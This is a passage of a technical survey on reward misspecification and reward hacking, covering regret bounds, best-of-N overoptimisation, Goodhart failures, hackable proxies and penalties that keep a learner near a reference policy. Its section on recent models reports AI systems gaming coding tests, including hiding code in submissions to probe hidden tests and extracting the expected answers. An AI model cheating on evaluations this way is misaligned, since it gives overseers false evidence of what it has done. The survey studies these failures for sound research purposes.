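V(comparator) − V(learner) ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²).

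With ε = 0.05, this is 0.125 for C = 100 and 0.5 for C = 1,600. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a loss of 0.5 is half the maximum possible reward.

A simple example shows why no algorithm can avoid this shortfall. Suppose the reference policy gives each of 100 answers 1% of the time. One answer has an intended reward of 0.5 and the others have 0, but the proxy gives 0 for all of them. The mean squared error is 0.0025, so ε is again 0.05, and a comparator that always gives the good answer has C = 100. The learner can't tell from the proxy which answer is good. It must assign a probability of 1% or less to at least one answer, and if that is the good one, the learner falls short of the comparator by at least 0.495. The general bound is smaller because it has to hold for every reference policy.

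Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches their lower bound up to a constant factor. The common method of sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward can do worse than this algorithm.

The lower bound is for the worst proxy with a given average error, and many proxies are less harmful. But it limits what anyone can guarantee from the average error alone, and the limit is tighter for more ambitious comparators. Suppose the intended rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each comparator samples only from some top fraction of those responses.

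| Comparator samples from | Intended reward | Coverage coefficient | Limit on comparator's error, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.500 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Best quarter | 0.875 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Best sixteenth | 0.969 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Best hundredth | 0.995 | 100 | 0.50 |

Moving from the best quarter to the best hundredth raises the comparator's reward by 0.12 but raises the limit on its error by 0.40. A stronger comparator usually has worse coverage because it gets its extra reward by doing things the reference policy rarely does. But if the reference policy already does the right thing 90% of the time, a comparator that always does it has a coverage coefficient of only 1.1.

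### Which average error to measure

A lower mean squared error doesn't always mean a better proxy. An example from Lee and colleagues can be adapted to a clinic with equal numbers of mild and severe cases. Drug X gives a reward of 0.875 in mild cases and 0.125 in severe ones, and drug Y gives 0.75 and 0, so X is better by 0.125 in both groups. But doctors have given X to only a quarter of the mild cases and three-quarters of the severe ones.

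In the records, the average reward is 0.3125 for X and 0.5625 for Y, because Y went mostly to patients who were going to do well anyway. Compare two models that ignore severity:

| Predicted reward | Drug X | Drug Y | Mean squared error | Error after subtracting the average in each context (σ) | Drug chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 0.105 | 0.162 | Y |
| Model 2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.281 | 0 | X |

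Model 1 fits the rewards much better than Model 2 but picks the wrong drug for every patient. More records of the same kind would make a learner more likely to choose Model 1. Model 2 badly underestimates the rewards in mild cases, but by the same amount for both drugs. Lee and colleagues show that fitting the differences in reward between actions in the same context, instead of the rewards themselves, selects Model 2.

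In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) raise another objection to squared error. Doubling every proxy reward changes its squared error but not which response has the highest proxy reward. They also doubt that a numerical intended reward means much if people only compare pairs of responses. Their alternative is the pairwise error, which is roughly how often the proxy and intended rewards rank two responses from the reference policy differently. With good coverage, a small pairwise error can guarantee a high win rate, which is how often the learner's response beats one from the reference policy.

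However, they also prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in average intended reward. A narrow win counts as much toward the win rate as a heavy defeat counts against it. If a policy's responses score 0.01 higher than the reference policy's in 95% of cases and 1 point lower in the other 5%, its win rate is 95% but its average reward is about 0.04 lower. The win rate may be the right measure for a chatbot's writing style, but someone who worries about rare disasters needs to know how large they are.

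### When the learner also sees some intended rewards

So far the proxy has been fixed, but the learner can often collect some intended rewards and fit the proxy to them. In Lee and colleagues' setting, the learner has a finite class F of reward models and N noisy observations of the intended reward for actions that the reference policy chose. Their lower bound is agnostic, meaning that it doesn't assume F contains the intended reward.

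Let e be the mean squared error of the best model in F. The symbol in their theorem is ε, but it stands for a quantity that is already squared, so Huang and colleagues' ε = 0.05 corresponds to e = 0.0025. For rewards between 0 and 1, there are cases in which every learner has an expected shortfall of at least

(1/48) × [√(C × e) + √(C × log₂|F| / N)].

The part that contains N shrinks as the learner collects more rewards, but the part with √(C × e) does not, even for a learner that chooses its policy without using any model in F. But the theorem requires e to be at most 1/(32C), so the part with √(C × e) never contributes more than about 0.004. The theorem is useful for confirming that error and coverage combine in this way, but this number is not an estimate of likely harm. The hard cases also involve more contexts as N grows, so the theorem doesn't show that a loss persists forever in any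 one problem.

In these hard cases, the model's errors are all on actions that the reference policy takes with probability 1/C, and the largest error is √(2 × C × e). The loss is therefore of the same order as the largest error, consistent with the earlier limit of 2ε for errors that are small everywhere. Coverage matters when a designer knows only the average error.

### Checking the proxy where the learner might go

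A penalty for leaving the reference policy limits the learner's coverage. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse training with the KL penalty from RLHF, with β in place of η, so a large β again means a weak penalty. They prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the proxy's error.

Each of these quantities differs from its counterpart in the bounds above. Regret here is the shortfall in penalized reward, meaning the intended reward minus the penalty, relative to the policy that maximizes it. The error is a variance, so a constant overestimate doesn't add to it. The coverage factor is the largest value of w(y) over all responses, whereas C(π) is the average. It covers every policy trained on a blend of the proxy and the intended reward.

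If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designers check the proxy on the base model's responses, the coverage factor is at most e^β, where e is now the constant 2.718. With a variance of 0.0025, the bound is 0.003 for β = 1, 0.075 for β = 3 and 0.93 for β = 5. A fairly strong penalty (small β) therefore gives a useful guarantee, although it also weakens the comparator.

Dandapanthula and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that has one good response and K bad ones. Suppose the intended reward is 0 for the good response and −1 for a bad one, but the proxy gives 1 for a bad one. If the base model gives a bad response once in 1,000 tries, the proxy's mean squared error is only 0.004. After training on this proxy, the model gives a bad response 0.3% of the time for β = 1, 13% for β = 5 and 96% for β = 10.

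The designers can also improve coverage by changing which responses they check. Dandapanthula and colleagues find the highest probability that any plausible trained model would give each response, then sample responses for expert review in proportion to that probability. They count a model as plausible if it is trained on a reward close to the current proxy, an assumption that designers typically can't verify.

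In the paper's simple example, a label corrects the proxy only for the response that received it. With 1,000 bad responses and β = 10, the paper's theorem implies that 1.8 million labels on the base model's responses would, with 95% probability, still leave a model that behaves badly at least 21% of the time. About 20,000 labels chosen by the paper's method would, also with 95% probability, reduce this rate to less than one in ten million. Real corrections usually carry over to similar responses, so the difference between the two labeling approaches should be smaller in practice. In the paper's experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, reward hacking persisted when the proxy was corrected with the base model's responses, and the paper's method reduced it.

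Designers who can label only an existing pool of data have less freedom. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) notes that if the pool lacks a feature direction that the optimal policy uses, no choice of labels can recover it.

### Distances between reward functions

Coverage coefficients are necessary because an average error depends on the policy that produced the data. Another approach compares the two reward functions across all states and actions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Euclidean distance between them can be badly misleading. Suppose three actions have intended rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the proxy gives 80, 50 and 20. The distance is about 95, but the proxy ranks every policy correctly. If the intended rewards are 0.02, 0.01 and 0 and the proxy gives 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the distance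 is only about 0.03, but the proxy reverses the ranking.

STARC distances avoid this in three steps:

1. Put each reward function in a standard form by removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. One such difference is a bonus for entering a state that the learner pays back on leaving it. Another is a shift of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leaves the action's average reward unchanged.
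2. Divide each result by its size, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The distance d is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1, where values near 1 indicate opposite rankings. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5, so a proxy at 0.5 is about as good as one picked at random.

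In the three-context example, this distance is 0.37. It doesn't depend on any reference policy, so it stays at 0.37 while the root-mean-square error falls from 0.058 to 0.0058 in the earlier table. This makes it a better warning, but computing it requires knowing the intended reward of actions that the reference policy hardly ever takes.

Skalse and colleagues prove a regret bound for these distances. Let V and V̂ here stand for expected discounted totals. If the proxy rates policy b at least as highly as policy a, then

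V(a) − V(b) ≤ U × (highest V − lowest V) × d,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of the distance. If a is the comparator and b is a learner with no regret against it, this limits the learner's loss without any coverage coefficient. A learner with some regret needs an additional term.

They also prove a bound in the other direction. For some pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order or as equal, the loss is at least another positive constant, L, times the same range times d. One question in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* is whether the intended reward falls smoothly or sharply as the proxy moves further from it. Together, the two bounds imply that the worst-case loss is proportional to d, up to constant factors. The theorems establish that U and L exist, but a designer has to calculate U for their own system to get a number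 from the bound.

In experiments on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a standard STARC distance. It was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two older distances.

Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the intended reward with a transformed version that ranks all policies identically. The correct distance is 0, but they estimated 0.90 because sampling noise could only increase the estimate. For the opposite reward, whose correct distance is 2, they estimated 1.71. The estimates still put the candidate rewards in the right order, so a designer could use them to choose between proxies, but not to certify that even a perfect proxy is close to the intended reward.

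## Why further optimisation can lower the intended reward

A bound on the distance between two rewards limits how much a learner can lose by following the proxy, but it doesn't show how the loss develops during training. Often the intended reward rises at first, because the two rewards mostly agree, and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is called a Goodhart failure, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

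Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimised a language model against a reward model that had learned from a "gold standard" reward. As optimisation continued, the gold-standard reward rose and then fell, though less steeply with larger reward models and more training data. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) recount this result in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* and offer a geometric explanation for the pattern.

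### Following the proxy to a boundary

A policy's visit frequencies are how often it takes each action in each state. Its value is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. If there are finitely many states and actions, the possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies that lie further in that direction earn more reward.

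Steepest ascent changes the policy in whatever way raises the proxy reward fastest. From a starting point inside the polytope, it moves in a straight line in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the intended reward is less than 90°, the intended reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it follows the face in a new direction that still raises the proxy reward but may lower the intended reward.

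In two dimensions, the polytope can be a square. Suppose half the questions that an assistant receives are ones it can answer and half are not. Users rate a correct answer 0.8, a confident guess 0.4 and a refusal 0, and these ratings are the proxy reward. The designers agree about answers and refusals but value a guess at −0.4. If the assistant answers a fraction x of the answerable questions and guesses on a fraction y of the others, then

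V̂ = 0.4x + 0.2y

V = 0.4x − 0.2y.

The angle between the two rewards is 53°. Training starts from a policy that responds to half the questions of each type.

| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy reward | Regret per question | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Halfway to the boundary | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| At the boundary | 1 | 0.75 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
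| End | 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.200 |

At first, the assistant answers more questions correctly but also guesses more, and the gain from the correct answers outweighs the harm from the guesses. Once it answers every answerable question, it can raise its ratings only by guessing more. Eliminating the last 0.05 of regret lowers the intended reward by 0.05. The best policy, which answers every answerable question and never guesses, would earn 0.4.

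A turn in the path can also help. If users rated guesses at −0.1, the path would turn the other way at the boundary, the assistant would stop guessing, and the intended reward would rise all the way to 0.4.

In larger problems the path meets many faces, and each turn could start a decline in the intended reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so the path bends further from the proxy's direction and a decline becomes more likely late in training. A decline requires the angle between the two rewards to be larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face, so it is less likely when the rewards are close. In the assistant example, these angles are 53° and 27°. Real training algorithms only approximate steepest ascent, so the geometry explains the general shape of the curve better than it predicts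 the exact peak.

### How often the intended reward falls

To estimate how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small simulated environments. These were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over, branching trees, and randomly generated processes with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions and set between 10% and 90% of the entries to zero. One function was the intended reward, and they made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. They then trained policies on each proxy at a range of optimisation strengths.

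In 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points, the intended reward peaked and then dropped. Any drop counted, however small. In separate runs, the drop tended to be larger when the angle between the rewards was wider, with a correlation of 0.29, while the number of states made no significant difference.

The 19.3% figure depends on how Karwowski and colleagues generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for deployed systems. Designers don't choose proxies at random, and they discard the ones that fail obvious checks. But the experiment shows that Goodhart failures don't require a contrived environment or a proxy built to be exploited.

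### Stopping before the turn

If designers know that the angle between the proxy and intended rewards is at most θ, they can stop training before the intended reward could start to fall. Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, so the proxy reward rises at cos φ times the fastest possible rate. The angle between the step and the intended reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ. The step would lower the intended reward if that angle exceeded 90°, which is possible exactly when cos φ < sin θ.

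The rule is therefore to stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of change in the visit frequencies falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. The gain per unit never increases under steepest ascent, so the stopping point has the highest worst-case intended reward on the path.

In the assistant example, the proxy reward rises at the full rate until the boundary and at 0.45 of that rate afterwards. Because 0.45 is below sin 53°, which is 0.80, the rule stops training at the boundary, where the intended reward peaks at 0.25. The rule also works in the three-context example, where the angle is about 44°. Starting from random choices, steepest ascent raises the intended reward from 0.29 to 0.63 and then lowers it to 0.53, and the rule stops it at 0.63. However, the intended reward at both stopping points is well below the best possible values, 0.4 and 0.8, because the rule only chooses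 a point on the path that the proxy determines.

It also depends on a correct bound for the angle. If the assistant's designers thought the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.34 and training would continue to the end. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the intended reward. Setting the bound too high is safe but makes training stop sooner.

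Even with a valid bound, the rule can miss gains in intended reward, because it stops training if any intended reward within the angle would fall, although most of the others would keep rising. In the experiments it prevented every drop, but the average loss of intended reward ranged from about 10% in the random processes to 44% in the cliff environments. The median loss in the random processes was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average. Since fewer than a fifth of the data points had any drop to prevent, the rule makes most sense where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain.

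Early stopping also conflicts with a regret guarantee. If the assistant stays at the boundary, its regret grows linearly, by 0.05 per question, and reaches 50,000 after a million questions. A learner with sublinear regret must eventually guess on nearly every question it can't answer.

### Picking the highest-scored of N answers

A Goodhart failure can occur without any training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A response may score highest because it is good or because the proxy overestimates its quality, and a larger N makes the sample more likely to include a rare, badly overestimated response.

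For example, suppose the reference policy gives a good response 20% of the time, with a proxy reward and an intended reward of 0.9 each. It gives a flawed response 0.1% of the time, with a proxy reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. Both rewards are 0 for all other responses.

| N | Chance of returning the flawed response | Average proxy reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.181 | 0.180 |
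| 10 | 1.0% | 0.806 | 0.796 |
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.899 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.963 | 0.331 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The proxy is correct on 99.9% of responses drawn from the reference policy, and its mean squared error under that policy is only 0.001. Up to about 25 draws, a larger N mainly improves the chance of finding a good response. Beyond that, it mainly raises the chance of selecting a response that the proxy overrates.

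Huang and colleagues prove that both effects appear in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, a comparator with coverage coefficient C and a large enough N, the comparator's advantage over best-of-N in intended reward is at most of order

C × log(1/ε²)/N + √(N × ε²),

where ε² is again the proxy's mean squared error. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the cost of exploiting the proxy's errors, and it grows with N. They also prove that for some proxies the loss really does grow like √(N × ε²), up to logarithms.

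Choosing N to balance the two terms gives a bound of order (C × ε²)^(1/3), again ignoring logarithms. The lower bound for any algorithm is of order √(C × ε²). With C = 5 and ε² = 0.001, as in the table, these expressions are 0.17 and 0.07. For some problems, no choice of N closes the gap. Best-of-N comes close to the better rate if no response is much more likely under the comparator than under the reference policy. But this still depends on choosing N well, and the best value can differ from prompt to prompt.

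### A more cautious way to choose

The difficulty with best-of-N is that N controls both how many responses the algorithm examines and how strongly it favours high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. If r̂(y) is the proxy reward of response y, the algorithm aims to give each response with probability

π_ref(y) × max(0, r̂(y) − λ)/β.

The designer chooses β, and the algorithm draws N responses to estimate the cutoff λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It then considers responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and returns the first one it accepts.

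Best-of-N can make a rare response up to about N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With InferenceTimePessimism, the limit is roughly 1/β however large N becomes, so more computation no longer means more exploitation. Its loss is at most of order

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

for any sufficiently large N. A large β makes the algorithm too timid, and a small one lets it exploit the proxy's errors. The best choice, β = √(ε²/C), makes all three terms equal and matches the lower bound.

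In the example, that choice is β = 0.014. With enough samples, the algorithm returns the flawed response 1.2% of the time and a good one otherwise, so the average intended reward is 0.889. This is slightly better than best-of-25, and it doesn't fall as N grows. If β were 0.0001 or less, however, the algorithm would always return the flawed response. The designer no longer risks examining too many responses but still has to choose β without knowing C or, usually, ε.

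Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the pessimistic method on school mathematics, harder mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, using four reward models and N = 8,192. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N made the language model Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate on school mathematics than it was without selection. With the pessimistic method, accuracy was 0.9% higher, a difference within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%.

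The pessimistic method had a higher average than best-of-N in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best β for each combination while keeping N fixed for best-of-N. It is therefore stronger evidence that pessimism protects against too large an N than that it beats best-of-N with a well-tuned N.

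### A win rate that says nothing about quality

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) contrasts the regret of best-of-N with its win rate against the reference policy. The win rate is scored by the proxy rather than by people's preferences.

If there are no ties, this win rate is N/(N + 1). The N candidates and the reference policy's single response are N + 1 draws from the same policy, so each is equally likely to have the highest score, and the single response wins with probability 1/(N + 1). Increasing N from 10 to 1,000 raises the win rate from 91% to 99.9%, but makes a loss that grows like √(N × ε²) ten times larger.

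The calculation doesn't use the quality of the proxy. A proxy that assigned random scores would have the same win rate, so a reader can infer only the value of N from a reported win rate of 99.9%.

Jain and colleagues add random noise to each score before choosing the highest, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model. The noise also limits overoptimisation. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, the win rate levels off below 1 as N grows, and the average overestimate levels off at the error variance divided by the noise scale.

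### Proxies that no policy can hack

All these remedies keep a flawed proxy and limit how hard the learner optimises it. An alternative is to look for a simplified proxy that is safe to optimise without limit, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower intended reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the intended reward.

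One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean each room or leave it, but becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, it earns an intended reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. If it cleans only the attic, it earns 1 on both. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher, even though its intended reward is lower.

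Skalse and colleagues show that, under general conditions, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy in the set the same value or rank the policies exactly as the intended reward does. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The policy set must contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. The intended reward must also differ between at least two policies in the set.

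The result holds for the set of all policies and for the set of policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the maximum. The problem therefore remains even when a regret bound limits the learner to policies with high proxy reward.

For finite policy sets, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. The proof gradually changes the intended reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. Just before any reversal, two policies must tie, and the reward at that point treats them as equal but does not reverse the order of any pair. The theorem is of limited practical help because constructing the proxy this way requires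 knowing the intended reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers learners that have the right reward but plan with a wrong model of how their actions affect the environment. Essentially the same impossibility result holds for large policy sets, but the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy on a finite policy set do not guarantee a safe model.

A hackable proxy may still be harmless in practice. Suppose the assistant's users gave no credit for guesses, so that V̂ = 0.4x. A policy that answers or guesses on every question would have a proxy reward of 0.4 and an intended reward of 0.2. A policy that answers three-quarters of the answerable questions and never guesses would earn 0.3 on both. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. But steepest ascent from the same starting point would raise x to 1 and leave y at 0.5, and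 the intended reward would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 without ever falling.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a good one should specify how low the intended reward must fall before the behaviour counts as reward hacking. The theorem still shows that if the learner can choose from a rich set of policies, a designer can't make unlimited optimisation safe just by leaving the less important details out of the reward.

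### High scores and failed tasks in recent models

The clearest recent measurements compare a model's test score with a separate judgement of whether it did the task. In March 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 patches written by AI models. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check whether a model has fixed a real software problem. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

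About half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough for the maintainers to merge, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that their projects had already merged. After this adjustment, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automated tests. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they did not fix the problem or broke other code. The models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the newest one was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

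METR (2026) reported a more extreme case in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave the model software tasks of varying length to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

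| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

These figures show how much the score depends on whether the evaluator can recognise cheating. METR does not consider any of them a robust measure of the model's ability.

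The two METR studies suggest that the fourth term is large, because the score overstated what the models had done, but neither study measured regret. A Goodhart failure requires further optimisation to lower the intended reward, and the studies can't establish that this happened because they tested finished models.

Reward hacking varies between models and tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight coding models on twenty tasks, with three runs of each, and reports that the hacking users had noticed in earlier Claude models no longer appears in recent ones. More models tended to attempt hacks on harder tasks, at the edge of what they could solve. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in 21 text games and measured separately how often models used them and how often they won without them. A model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another, so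 finding no hacking on one test is weak evidence that the model won't hack on another.

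## Choosing a comparator when the reward is in doubt

Early stopping and pessimistic sampling limit how hard a learner optimises a flawed proxy, but a standard regret guarantee still compares the learner with the policy that has the highest proxy reward. Designers can instead compare the learner with a policy they already trust. Or they can keep the best policy as the comparator and change how the learner chooses or what feedback it gets. Either way, they must replace the assumption that the proxy is correct with another one.

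### Staying near a reference policy

Designers usually pick a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they are used to seeing. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, uses this idea to define reward hacking. A reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the intended reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy earns less intended reward than the reference policy.

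The definition of reward hacking deliberately excludes some bad outcomes. A learner that maximises the negative of the intended reward does terribly, but this doesn't count as hacking because nobody would call that negative a proxy. A mediocre learner hasn't hacked the reward either, unless it does worse than the reference policy. The proxy and the intended reward may differ by any amount where the reference policy never goes.

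Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the intended and proxy rewards under the reference policy. Let C(π) be the coverage coefficient, now calculated from how often each policy visits each state and action. If π does only things that the reference policy sometimes does, then

[V(π) − V(reference)]/σ ≥ (1/r) × {[V̂(π) − V̂(reference)]/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) × (C(π) − 1))}.

To see why, we can rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the intended reward, plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the intended reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error under π to at most √(C(π) − 1). Subtracting √(1 − r²) times this limit from the gain in proxy reward, then dividing by r, gives the bound.

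One way to use the bound is to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ̂√(1 − r²) × √(C(π) − 1), where C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. The reference policy has no penalty and a guaranteed change of zero, so the policy with the highest penalised reward earns at least as much intended reward as the reference policy, though possibly no more.

In the three-context example, with the reference policy that takes the best action 98% of the time, r is 0.85 and the bound gives these results:

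| Policy | Proxy reward | Proxy reward minus penalty | Guaranteed change in intended reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest proxy reward | 0.867 | 0.566 | −0.286 or better | −0.251 |
| Highest penalized reward | 0.801 | 0.794 | +0.008 or better | +0.011 |

The proxy overrates action 3 in context C. The policy in the last row takes that action in that context about 1.5% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference policy. The last-row policy still exploits the error a little, but it gains more by avoiding the reference policy's other mistakes.

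### Why the penalty acts on visit frequencies

The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares the trained policy's action probabilities with the reference policy's in each state. For a chatbot that gives a single response, this is equivalent to comparing visit frequencies. In longer tasks, small changes in behaviour can add up. Suppose the reference policy takes a damaging action with probability 0.01% at each step, and the trained policy takes it with probability 1%. The probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but over 100 steps the chance of damage rises from about 1% to 63%.

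*Correlated Proxies* gives an example from a diabetes treatment simulator, where the proxy includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a lower bound on the change in intended reward.

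The chi-squared penalty is also harsher than the KL penalty on behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If a policy does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, each occurrence contributes about 7 to the KL divergence and about 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence. Nobody can calculate visit frequencies directly in a large environment, so the method trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimates the ratio of frequencies from its output.

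The experiments cover traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a robot that waters tomatoes, and a language model. The tomato robot's proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered to it. The table gives the median intended reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on intended reward |
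|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, the learner did worse than the reference policy in every environment. With the chi-squared penalty on visits, it did better in every environment, although its advantage over KL for the language model was within the variation between runs. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the intended reward, which a designer normally can't observe.

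### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter guarantee from the same assumption. They let the intended reward be any function that has correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour, and they train the learner to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. If z is the policy's gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, then

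[V(π) − V(reference)]/σ ≥ r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(C(π) − 1 − z²).

The z² reduces the penalty for changes that raise the proxy reward. In the three-context example, the guaranteed change for the policy with the highest proxy reward becomes −0.252, almost exactly the actual change of −0.251. For the policy with the highest penalized reward, the guarantee rises from 0.008 to 0.011.

The worst reward in such a broad set may be implausible, and preparing for it can make the learner too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a variant in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and the distance between cars. Designers can then use the worst-case weights to see where a policy is most vulnerable. The variant did better when the features were right but less well when the intended reward depended on other features.

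Their methods had better worst-case rewards than the earlier one, as expected of methods that optimise this quantity. They also found that the earlier experiments had undertrained the second network, so some policies still went to places the reference policy never visited. Neither bound applies there, because the correlation is measured only on the reference policy's behaviour. Training the network for longer made these visits much rarer, even with the old penalty.

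Choosing r remains difficult because a value that is too high invalidates the guarantee, while one that is too low wastes opportunities. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They acknowledge there is no principled way to choose r.

### Randomising among good options

Quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Jessica Taylor, doesn't require a reference policy. In the simplest version, the learner visits every state, picks one at random from those with a proxy reward of at least δ, and stays there.

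Suppose at most q of the n states have a wrong reward. Suppose also that good states are plentiful, so that for any δ at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. The learner then chooses among at least (1 − δ)n states. Even if the corrupt ones are worth nothing, its average intended reward is at least

δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)n)).

A higher δ raises the reward of the good states but leaves fewer of them relative to the corrupt ones. The best choice is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the average shortfall per step to 1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

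With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, δ is 0.968. The learner picks from at least 32 states, so it has about a 3% chance of choosing the corrupt one, and its average shortfall is at most 0.06. This bound rises to 0.19 if one state in a hundred is corrupt and to 0.53 if one in ten is.

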